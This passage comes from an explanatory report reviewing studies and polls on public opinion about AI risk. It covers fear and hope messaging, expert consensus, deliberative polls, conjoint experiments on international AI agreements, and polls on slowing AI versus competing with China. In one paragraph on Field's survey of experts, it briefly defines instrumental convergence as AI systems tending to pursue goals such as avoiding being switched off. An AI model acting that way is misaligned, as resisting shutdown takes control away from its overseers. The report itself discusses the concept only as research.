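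The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% rated the risk of an AI catastrophe 7 out of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it 1 was a third of the control group's. The fearful article's effect might have been larger if readers had not found it less credible.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance, so they don't show that hope works better than fear here. People who felt more afraid tended to support regulation more, whichever article they had read. The hopeful article aroused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this by making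 regulation look more effective.

The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Feeling fearful was associated with more support for the pause, and feeling hopeful with less. Those who read the fearful article and those who read the hopeful one were both somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk.

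The student had only a summer for the project and acknowledges testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The student also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The student assigned the articles at random but couldn't do the same with readers' feelings, so it is less certain that fear and hope explain the articles' effects than that the articles had those effects.

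Research on other dangers makes the general pattern more believable. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, many of them about health. On average, the messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, and they worked better when they also told people how to avoid the harm. A campaign for an AI treaty may especially need to explain how the harm can be avoided, because many Britons already doubt that countries can cooperate on AI safety. Making the danger sound worse would not give them a reason to think a treaty could work.

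### What experts believe about the climate

Campaigners can also tell people what experts think. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on climate change, because about 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet and much of the public thinks the figure is lower. According to the gateway belief model, a theory from Sander van der Linden and colleagues, people who learn that scientists agree become more confident that climate change is real and more worried about it, and this increases their support for action.

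In a study published in 2024, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested the message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. They reported the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary, which allows comparison between questions that use different scales.

| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many climate scientists agree | 0.47 |
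| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05, not clearly different from zero |
| Support for public action | 0.02, not clearly different from zero |

The message corrected people's mistake about what scientists think, but it changed their own beliefs only a little and their support for action hardly at all. A 2022 meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues of 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines found a similar pattern, with an effect of 0.55 on perceived scientific agreement and 0.12 on people's own beliefs.

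Hoes and Gilardi's existential-risk headlines had an effect of 0.2 standard deviations or slightly more, assuming answers to their five-point question had a typical standard deviation of about 1.2 points. That is larger than the climate message's effect on beliefs, but it doesn't mean that headlines are better than expert consensus, because people already knew a lot about climate change in 2024 and many Americans had heard little about AI risk.

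### What experts believe about AI

AI experts agree much less about the danger. Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most from a list of 24. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, made the top three for 26.8% of them. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so the experts shared some priorities, but no risk made the top three for a majority.

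A campaigner can still report expert opinion truthfully, but different true statements may have opposite effects. In Field's survey, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That sounds like a consensus, but someone could agree and still think a catastrophe very unlikely. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put a 5% chance on an outcome as bad as human extinction.

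When AI Impacts told people that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, their own estimates fell, probably because most had started above 5%. Someone who starts at 20% and moves halfway toward the experts ends at 12.5%, while someone who starts at 1% ends at 3%. Messages about scientific agreement on climate change move people in the intended direction because most people underestimate that agreement. A campaigner who quotes the 5% figure to Americans who already think extinction is likely may reassure them.

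Two preregistered experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found that messages about scientific consensus increased support for beneficial uses of AI. The results suggest that people listen to experts about AI, but they don't show that expert warnings would make people favour limits on it.

The most common objection Rethink Priorities heard to the 2023 statement was that other problems matter more. Citing expert opinion also doesn't answer this objection, because someone can accept everything AI experts believe about extinction and still think climate change is more urgent.

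### How long the effects last

Most of the AI experiments measured opinion right after people had read something, which is when an effect is likely to be largest. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia became more concerned after reading any of several stories about AI harms. Everyone read a story, so part of the increase could have come from being asked about AI twice. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of people who attended a talk at Harvard, has the same limitation.

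Evidence from other subjects is mixed on how long persuasion lasts. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby reported in 2018 that newspaper opinion pieces changed readers' views on policy for at least a month. In a 2022 paper, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood followed Americans through four surveys after they had read articles about climate science. The articles made readers' beliefs more accurate and increased their desire for government action, but both effects faded, and reading sceptical opinion pieces weakened them further.

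AI messages may be even more vulnerable to opposition. When AI Impacts added counterarguments to its arguments for AI risk, the average effect reversed, and people thought doom less likely than before. The result comes from one quick online survey, and rebuttals to the counterarguments might have changed it again. But experiments usually present only one side, while a real campaign for a treaty would face companies and researchers who disagree. Negotiating and ratifying the treaty could take years, so campaigners would probably have to keep making their case for as long as their opponents did.

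## Whether knowledge and deliberation change people's views

A person can find a warning persuasive without understanding the danger it describes. Research on other sciences gives reasons to doubt that people would worry more about AI risk if they learned more about it, though campaigners who want the public to understand the risk tend to assume they would.

Scientists and governments have often made a similar assumption about other technologies. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) describes it as the "deficit model", in which people resist nuclear energy or genetic science out of ignorance, superstition and fear, and would move closer to expert opinion if they understood the science. The model predicts that knowledge will reassure people, whereas campaigners against superintelligence expect it to alarm them. But experts disagree about the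 danger of AI, so it is unclear which way people's views would shift if they moved closer to expert opinion.

### Scientific knowledge and attitudes to science

Allum and colleagues tested the deficit model on 193 national surveys conducted in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. The surveys included short quizzes (do lasers work by focusing sound waves?) and questions about attitudes (does modern science do more harm than good?). For each survey, they estimated how attitudes varied with quiz scores among people of the same age, sex and level of education.

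People who knew more were slightly more favourable. Across all the topics, a quiz score one standard deviation higher went with an attitude about 0.08 standard deviations more positive. The figure was 0.14 for attitudes to science in general, roughly zero for genetically modified food, and slightly negative for environmental science. Knowledge of biology predicted views on genetically modified food better than general knowledge did (about 0.07, adding up the model's coefficients). If AI is similar, teaching people how computers work would do little to change their views on losing control of a superintelligence, and only knowledge of the argument about losing control would matter much.

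Knowing more about science is weakly linked to liking it. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found the link in all but one of 144 countries. The link doesn't show that learning science makes people like it, since people who already like science probably learn more of it.

An average near zero can also hide large differences. Allum and colleagues cite a 1992 study of agricultural biotechnology in which high knowledge went with both very positive and very negative attitudes. In that case, knowledge could strongly affect people's views without shifting the public's average view.

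### When knowledge goes with division

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and gave them a science quiz and 14 mathematical word problems. People with higher scores were very slightly less worried about climate change (correlations of −0.05 for science and −0.09 for mathematics). If ignorance explained low concern, they should have been more worried.

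Values made a much bigger difference. People who favoured equality and collective action rated the risk of climate change at 7.4 on average, while those who favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom rated it at 3.15. Higher science and mathematics scores went with slightly more concern in the egalitarian group (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less in the hierarchical group (−0.12), so the gap was widest among people with the highest scores. Kahan and colleagues found that the gap over nuclear power also widened as scores rose.

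Kahan and colleagues suggest that people have a sensible reason to hold beliefs that suit their group. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but it can lose them friends. Someone who works at an oil refinery and worries aloud about global warming may find that colleagues start avoiding them. People who are good with evidence are also good at finding reasons to keep their group's belief. Kahan and colleagues call this interpretation provisional, and their survey can't confirm it. Zaller's theory of elite cues could explain the same result, because people who know more science probably also follow politics more closely and hear more from their own side's leaders. The effect is also small, since a correlation of −0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in concern within the hierarchical group.

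Later research mostly supports a weaker version of the claim. Pew Research Center found that where science knowledge affected Americans' views on climate change, it did so among Democrats but not Republicans. That also widens the gap, but only one side moves. *The link between education and support for climate change is weaker among right-wing people in developed countries* (Ellwood 2020) describes a study of more than 60 countries in which the effect of education depended on both ideology and national wealth. *Truth over identity?* (2022) reports a test of the theory on more than 44,000 people in 23 countries, which concluded that it "weakly replicates". The strong American pattern may therefore be a poor guide to opinion elsewhere, including in China.

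The pattern also depends on the subject. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, people with more education and science knowledge were more divided along political or religious lines over stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, but showed little sign of such division over nanotechnology. Knowledge seems to go with division mainly on questions where political or religious groups have already taken sides.

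Those surveys compare different people at one moment, so they can't show how someone responds to new evidence. *Contested science* tested this in an experiment, and only 11.9% of participants became more extreme in their earlier belief about climate change. For nanotechnology it was 8.8%, and nearly all of those participants already believed strongly in its benefits. Campaigners who give people evidence about AI therefore have little reason to fear that most of them will become more extreme in their existing views.

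Opinion on AI is probably more politically divided than opinion on nanotechnology, but less than opinion on climate change. In YouGov's polls, American liberals' and conservatives' views of the risk have already begun to diverge. If the parties' leaders adopt opposing positions, people who learn about AI later may learn about it as part of a political argument.

### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One of Kestin's counterarguments was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to interpret human values.

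For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience of about 180 people before and after the event. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if nobody did much to restrain the companies building it. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

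| How much people had heard of the arguments before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. Newcomers moved the most, and none of the self-described experts became more worried. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. That is possible, but the fall among experts comes from just two people. People who had heard the arguments before may simply have already taken them into account.

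Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well did not give significantly higher estimates than people who had barely heard of them. If learning the arguments caused a lasting rise in concern, the well-informed would probably have started higher. But newcomers who attend a talk with such an alarming title are probably more worried than most newcomers, which could have hidden a difference between the two groups.

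This self-selection limits what we can learn from the event about the wider public. Even before the talk, 93% of the 89 people who completed both surveys agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. Another 40 people completed the first survey but not the second. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave before the second survey or ignore it, the true rise was smaller than the measured one.

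The study also had no control group. Little else could have changed people's minds within an hour, so the event almost certainly caused the new answers, but it is less certain that those answers reflect new beliefs. Soares, who co-wrote the study, had just spent an hour explaining why the danger was grave, and some people may have felt expected to give a higher number. A second audience, asked the same questions before and after a talk on another subject, would have shown how much answers drift without any argument about AI. To measure the social pressure, Kestin and Soares would also have needed to ask again weeks later, away from the hall.

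Two details of the survey could also have affected the results. People chose from seven ranges, and the study used the middle of each, so someone who moved from 59% to 61% would count as moving from 50% to 70%. The survey also asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People who had just heard a persuasive new argument might have rated their prior familiarity lower as a result, which would make newcomers seem easier to persuade.

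Confidence also rose, with the largest increase (0.8 points on a five-point scale) among people who had heard only a little about the subject. The survey did not test knowledge, so we can't tell whether these people understood the arguments better or only felt surer.

### What AI experts know about the arguments

Field looked at knowledge more directly by asking AI experts how well they knew particular ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. This idea is central to the case that a superintelligence would be dangerous, yet 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had heard only the name. For scalable oversight, ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58%.

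Experts who knew these ideas were less dismissive of the danger. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

The evidence for this is weak, however. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety. About 9% of the sample worked on AI safety, and most of those came from a fellowship programme in the field. They knew the ideas much better than other respondents and were far more concerned,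 so this group could have produced much of the correlation. The response rate was also low, as only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied.

Field also gave each participant one of four short readings. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. None clearly changed the experts' views. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

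The result also depends on what counts as being informed. In Field's data, the most concerned experts knew slightly less than the others about machine learning and engineering. A sceptic could cite the data to argue that worried people don't know enough about how AI systems work, and a worried expert could cite them to argue that sceptics haven't read the arguments.

### How a deliberative poll works

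Neither the Harvard audience nor Field's experts resemble the general public, and neither group heard a full case from both sides. A deliberative poll is designed to solve both problems. James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, began developing the method in the late 1980s and held the first such poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026).

In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a sample of the population and invite some of them to deliberate, usually for a weekend. Participants receive briefing materials that give arguments for and against each proposal and that an advisory committee has checked for balance. They discuss the proposals in small groups and agree on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree. Afterwards the participants take the same survey again. A control group takes the survey both times without deliberating.

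To find the effect of deliberation, researchers subtract the change in the control group from the change among the participants:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before).

This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a week of news about AI.

### What happened when people deliberated about AI

In October 2023, Meta held a deliberative poll with Stanford on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in control groups. Participants rated proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

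| Country | Proposal with the largest shift | Shift relative to controls | Proposals with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Chatbots should use people's past conversations, even without telling them | −1.15 | 7 |
| Germany | Chatbots should get information mainly from the user's national organisations | +1.01 | 8 |
| Spain | Chatbots should use past conversations if people know and can delete them | +0.99 | 11 |
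| United States | Chatbots should use people's past conversations, even without telling them | −0.60 | 4 |

Most opinions changed little. Chang and colleagues compared the groups on about 36 proposals in each country, so chance could produce around two significant results per country. The four American shifts are not many more than that.

American participants' support for using past conversations without telling people fell by 0.97 points, but the control group's support also fell, by almost 0.4 points. Without the control group, researchers would have attributed the whole drop to deliberation.

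After the event, more participants knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (to make things up). The share rose from 40% to 60% among Germans and from 34% to 50% among Americans. The share who thought AI had a positive impact also rose, from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. It rose in Brazil and Germany too, but by less than in Spain. These figures only compare answers before and after the event, so some of the rise may have had other causes.

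Learning about a flaw in AI did not necessarily make people like it less. In Spain, the share who agreed that chatbots repeat biases in their training data rose by 11 points, even as general opinion of AI improved. Participants seem to have become more particular about when companies could use AI, especially whether users knew about it and had agreed to it.

Views generally converged between people who had used chatbots and people who had not, as Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* also notes. But some other groups moved apart. In Brazil, the gap between men and women on whether chatbots should seem human grew from 7 to 14 points. In Germany, people under 25 and older people moved further apart on whether chatbots should be allowed to say offensive things.

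The samples were better than Harvard's but not perfect. Only 9.4% of the more than 16,000 people who took the first survey went on to deliberate. The control groups also came from people who had expressed interest in taking part, which makes the comparison fairer, but filling in a second survey was much easier than giving up a weekend. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 proposals before the event. These included the proposal with the largest German shift. Participants had started 0.7 points below the controls on it, so some of the shift may have been a return to a more typical level of support. Meta also had a commercial interest in the subject and chose the four countries.

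Two later deliberations covered uses of AI other than chatbots. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one held in October 2025 with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. The participants discussed a Colorado law on systems that help make decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. The Colorado group was so small that its percentages have a margin of error of about 14 points, so only very large changes there would be convincing. Stanford CDDRL reports on the other, a November 2025 forum in which 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf.

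Participants in these three events considered existing products, whose makers can change a setting if the public objects, rather than human extinction or a treaty. People can use their own experience to weigh a chatbot's convenience against a loss of privacy, but nobody has experience of superintelligence. In a deliberation about extinction, participants would also have to judge between experts who disagree about whether the danger is real, which is harder than choosing between rules for a product whose flaws everyone acknowledges. The growing approval of AI in Meta's forum therefore doesn't show that deliberating about extinction would make people calmer about it.

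### More concerned, more moderate or more divided

Newcomers who hear a strong case for the danger probably become more concerned, at least briefly. There is much less evidence that concern keeps growing as people learn more. Balanced discussion of ordinary AI products made people slightly more favourable towards them and more insistent on consent, so it seems to have moderated their views more than it alarmed them. People seem most likely to stay divided if AI becomes a partisan issue before most of them have learned much about it.

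Deliberation may limit that division. An American deliberative poll on voting rules and other democratic reforms brought Democrats and Republicans closer together on many questions, according to Stanford CDDRL. Kahan and colleagues argue that clearer information will not end a dispute between groups with different values. They recommend that people each group trusts present the evidence in ways that don't threaten the group's values. For AI, that might mean a general explains the risk to one audience and a union leader to another.

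A useful test would combine Harvard's subject with Stanford's method. Organisers could ask both of Field's camps to write the briefing, have a random sample discuss extinction and a possible treaty, and survey the participants and a control group again six months later. If the participants were more worried than the control group, that would be much better evidence that understanding produces concern than any study of people who chose to attend a talk.

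Informing the people who negotiate a treaty might not be enough, because officials who understand the case for it very well could still divide over it. *Understanding factual belief polarization* cites research by Lee and colleagues in which government officials had more accurate beliefs than ordinary citizens, but the officials' views followed party lines more closely on some issues.

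## Which terms of an international AI agreement people will accept

An agreement on advanced AI would require specific sacrifices, and someone who is convinced that AI is dangerous can still refuse one of them. For example, a voter may want development to slow down but not want Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Polls about "international regulation" can't identify such voters because the questions don't mention these sacrifices. Researchers have only recently begun to test how people react to individual features of AI rules, and most of the evidence on costs, enforcement and cheating comes from climate policy and nuclear arms control.

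### How a conjoint experiment isolates one feature

Suppose 60% of people support a plan for AI safety rules that governments would write and apply worldwide. Some may like that it puts safety first, and others that it stops companies from writing their own rules. A few may support it despite disliking international bodies. Researchers can't tell from the 60% figure which features attracted supporters. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two plans at a time, and a computer picks each plan's features at random. Plans that put safety first are then as likely as any others to be international or to come from governments, so if people choose them more often, safety must be the reason.

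Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a December 2025 experiment of this kind with 14,239 adults in seven countries. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals and chose one proposal from each pair. Three pairs were about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Each proposal aimed either to make people safer from AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally.

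The result for each feature is its marginal mean, the share of proposals with that feature that people chose:

marginal mean for safety = safety proposals chosen / safety proposals shown.

People preferred safety to innovation by about 12 points (56% to 44%). They also preferred governments to firms, and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each.

The 12-point gap understates how often safety won when it competed directly with innovation. The survey software never paired two identical proposals, so each proposal could face seven others, and three of those had the same purpose. When both proposals in a pair put safety first, people had to choose one and reject the other, so half of them won whatever people thought about safety. If *p* is how often safety beat innovation when the two competed, then

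56% = (3/7 × 50%) + (4/7 × *p*),

which makes *p* about 60%. The same correction turns the 3-point gaps into gaps of about 5 points, or roughly 53% to 47%.

Even this doesn't mean that 60% of people prefer safety, because conjoint results mix how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it, as Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik pointed out in 2022. Suppose 40% of people always choose the safety proposal, while the other 60% slightly prefer innovation but consider it only when the two proposals are otherwise the same, which happens in a quarter of the contests between safety and innovation. In the rest, the second group decides by other features and so picks the safety proposal half the time by chance. Safety would then win 62.5% of all contests (40% + 60% × 3/4 × 1/2), although most people prefer innovation. The example is artificial, but it shows why a conjoint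 result doesn't predict how a treaty would do in a referendum.

Many of the choices were probably hasty. People picked the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered almost as much as its purpose. About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check. Neither problem seems to have produced the main result, because the computer assigned features to both positions equally, and preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check.

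### Preferences in seven countries

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Leaning towards safety | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
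| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

The lean towards safety in China could be due to chance (*p* = 0.072), though it became statistically significant when Lundgren and Tallberg left out the survey weights. More important for a treaty, China and the United States, which would have to lead it, are the only two of the seven countries surveyed whose people did not prefer international rules. Taking the seven countries together, people wanted international rules most for AI in warfare, the topic closest to a security agreement. But Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules there, and Americans again had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to research on trade and the environment, where people's views reflect their country's competitive position.

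People who prefer national rules may still accept a treaty. Participants also rated each proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and even proposals with the less popular features averaged above the midpoint. Chinese respondents liked government authority more than respondents in any other country did, and a treaty would combine it with the international rules they liked less. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated support for whole packages, and the combination of safety, government authority and international rules did fairly well in China, Europe and the United States.

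These proposals left out nearly everything that would make an AI treaty difficult, including what safety would cost, who would check compliance and whether a rival would be a member. They dealt with existing uses of AI and did not mention superintelligence.

*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports an earlier experiment that tested the terms of a global agreement in more detail. Between June and August 2024, 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China compared proposals that varied in how many of the world's 195 countries would take part (40, 80, 120 or 160), who would write the agreement, how strictly it would be enforced and which danger it would address. People cared most about broad participation. In all six countries, they preferred an agreement written by the United Nations to one written by the United States, China,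 the European Union, or India and Brazil together.

The preference for broad participation could be a problem for a treaty that starts with two countries. MIRI's draft relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, which people may see as less fair or less effective than an agreement with 160 members. However, Gallego and colleagues did not test a proposal written jointly by the two rivals, which people might like better than one written by either alone.

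### Whether worried people want a treaty

Informing the public can help bring about an agreement only if people who come to see AI as dangerous become more willing to accept the agreement's terms. Lundgren and Tallberg's results partly support this. Before the experiment, they asked people whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to human society. Those who saw a risk chose safety over innovation more often than those who saw an opportunity. The two groups differed much less in their preferences about who should make the rules and at what level.

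The preference for international rules depended less on risk perception than on whether people thought their country should work with others to solve global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. People who agreed preferred international rules, while those who disagreed had essentially no such preference. So a campaign that raises risk perception may increase demand for safety without increasing demand for a treaty. A government could meet the demand for safety with domestic rules, or with rules that restrain its own companies less than a treaty would.

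General knowledge of AI made little difference to whether people preferred safety or innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg asked three factual questions, such as which of several companies worked on AI, and people who got all three right preferred safety about as much as everyone else. These questions don't test whether people understand how a superintelligence might escape control, so the result is only weak evidence about how that understanding affects their preference.

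*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a closer link between wanting oversight and wanting it to be international. It draws on a survey of 2,000 American adults, carried out for the research institute RAND in March and April 2025. People rated how important it was to monitor the most capable AI systems, then chose whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems. In the statistical model, each extra point of importance multiplied the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 1.23, so the odds were about 2.8 times as high for someone who answered 10 as for someone who answered 5.

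The most popular answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who did choose an option picked a multinational or public-private partnership. But a public-private partnership could be entirely American, and a multinational one might consist of American allies. The question was also about who should run advanced AI, and people might trust a partnership to operate a system without wanting it to stop their own country from building one.

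People who see more risk in AI can also hold views that would make a treaty harder. In the nine-country survey on military AI, they were more favourable to its military use. The link was weak, with each extra point on the seven-point risk scale associated with only 0.10 points more support on another seven-point scale, compared with 0.45 for perceived benefits. But the risk scale included questions about losing control and existential threats, the dangers that campaigners talk about. *Beyond Killer Robots* also reports a positive link between perceived risk and support for a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, the least popular use in every country.

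People don't necessarily want a treaty about the AI risk that worries them most. When Gallego and colleagues asked about seven AI risks, people most often named autonomous weapons and job losses as their main concern. Yet in the experiment, proposals to protect user data got the most support. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that people may expect international rules to work better for data. If they're right, campaigners may have to persuade people both that extinction is possible and that a treaty could prevent it.

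None of these links shows that changing people's perception of risk would change what they accept. Researchers randomized the features of each proposal but could not randomize people's attitudes. Someone with a general distrust of new technology might both see AI as a risk and prefer safety. "Opportunity or risk" is also close to "innovation or safety", so part of the link may come from people answering almost the same question twice. To test whether concern changes preferences, researchers would have to give a random half of participants information about the danger and then ask everyone to choose between agreements.

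### An early experiment on the arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a similar experiment in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, published in 2019. Everyone read that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for uses such as autonomous weapons and surveillance. Some then read one of three short news articles, and a control group read none. The first article said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two said an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. One of these quoted Elon Musk on the danger, and the other quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

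On average, participants weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. They also weakly agreed that it should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". The two answers were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so supporting cooperation did not generally mean opposing a military build-up.

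*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports only one clear effect from the three articles, which was that the one quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. None of the articles clearly made people more willing to give up American advantages. The Musk result could be due to chance. Three articles and two statements gave six effects to test, and if none were real, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶, treating the tests as independent). The article quoting Hawking also described the same danger and had no clear effect, which is another reason to be cautious about the Musk result.

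This experiment took place more than four years before ChatGPT's public release, and its participants read about war between countries instead of loss of control, so Americans today might respond differently. But it tested whether a warning makes people accept a concession, which few later studies have done for AI.

### Slower progress

Pollsters have asked about slower AI progress more than any other concession an agreement might involve. Most Americans accept it, at least when the question is vague about what they would give up. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2025) found that almost three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proved it safe. Such figures depend on the alternative that pollsters offer, as responses to AIPI's questions about a temporary ban showed.

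People often still accept some delay after hearing the case against it. In *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults whether the government should test AI programs before companies or agencies use them for important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. They first read arguments on both sides. An argument for caution "even if it means slowing down some innovation" convinced 84%. An argument that caution would hurt innovation and deprive people of some of AI's benefits convinced 60%, so at least 44% found both convincing. After reading the arguments, 79% favoured the tests.

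That result shows that people can recognise a drawback and still accept it. But a test for loan software might delay a product by months, while MIRI's draft treaty could halt progress towards superintelligence for decades. CBS News reports that Americans are optimistic about scientific advances from AI. Someone who accepts "slower innovation" might hesitate if the question included a specific example, such as a delayed cancer treatment, and none of these surveys included one.

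Pollsters have more often asked about losing ground to China. In December 2025, eight in ten American voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks of AI, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*). Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters a more direct question in April 2026, and a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it, though support was stronger among Democrats and independents.

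Politico's September 2026 poll was less encouraging for campaigners. It found that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but that people were "split" on whether slowing down and potentially falling behind was acceptable (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). The two polls used different wording, and one surveyed voters while the other surveyed adults in general. "Stricter rules" may also sound like less of a sacrifice than "slowing down". Treating either result as the public's settled view would be risky. Change Research found in March 2025 that most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

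Americans seem to value human control over AI more than competition with China when they rate the two separately. Ortutay and Sanders report that in an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But respondents didn't have to choose between the two, and a person who calls control "extremely important" may believe that the US has to beat China to keep it.

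These questions are also about whether the United States should slow down when China may not, whereas an agreement would slow both. People who accept a unilateral slowdown should find a mutual one easier to accept, provided they believe China would comply. Support for an agreement could therefore be higher than the polls on falling behind suggest, or lower if people think China would cheat.

### Equal limits with a rival

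Whether people think equal limits are fair depends partly on who they think is ahead. In the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% of adults thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered them about equal, and 33% weren't sure. MIRI's draft treats the United States as the leader, so MIRI worries about Americans giving up a lead that few of them believe they have.

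Beliefs about which country is ahead in AI could raise or lower support for a freeze. Someone who thinks China is ahead may reject a freeze because it would make China's advantage permanent, or welcome it because it would stop the gap from growing. Telling people which country is ahead could therefore change their view of the same terms, but none of the AI surveys has tested this.

Americans disagree about how important it is to be first in AI. Pew Research Center found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. Leading was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans but 34% of Democrats, and to 56% of people aged 65 or over but 26% of those under 30. A year earlier, Sargent and colleagues found that 72% rated American leadership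 at 6 or more out of 10, but the two scales are too different to show that opinion has changed.

People who were more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to trust the American government or private firms to run advanced systems. Sargent and colleagues think the United States may have to reduce its wider tensions with China before Americans will accept governance by foreign institutions. But people don't always act on strong feelings about the rivalry. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* notes that a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in both main American app stores after its release in January 2025.

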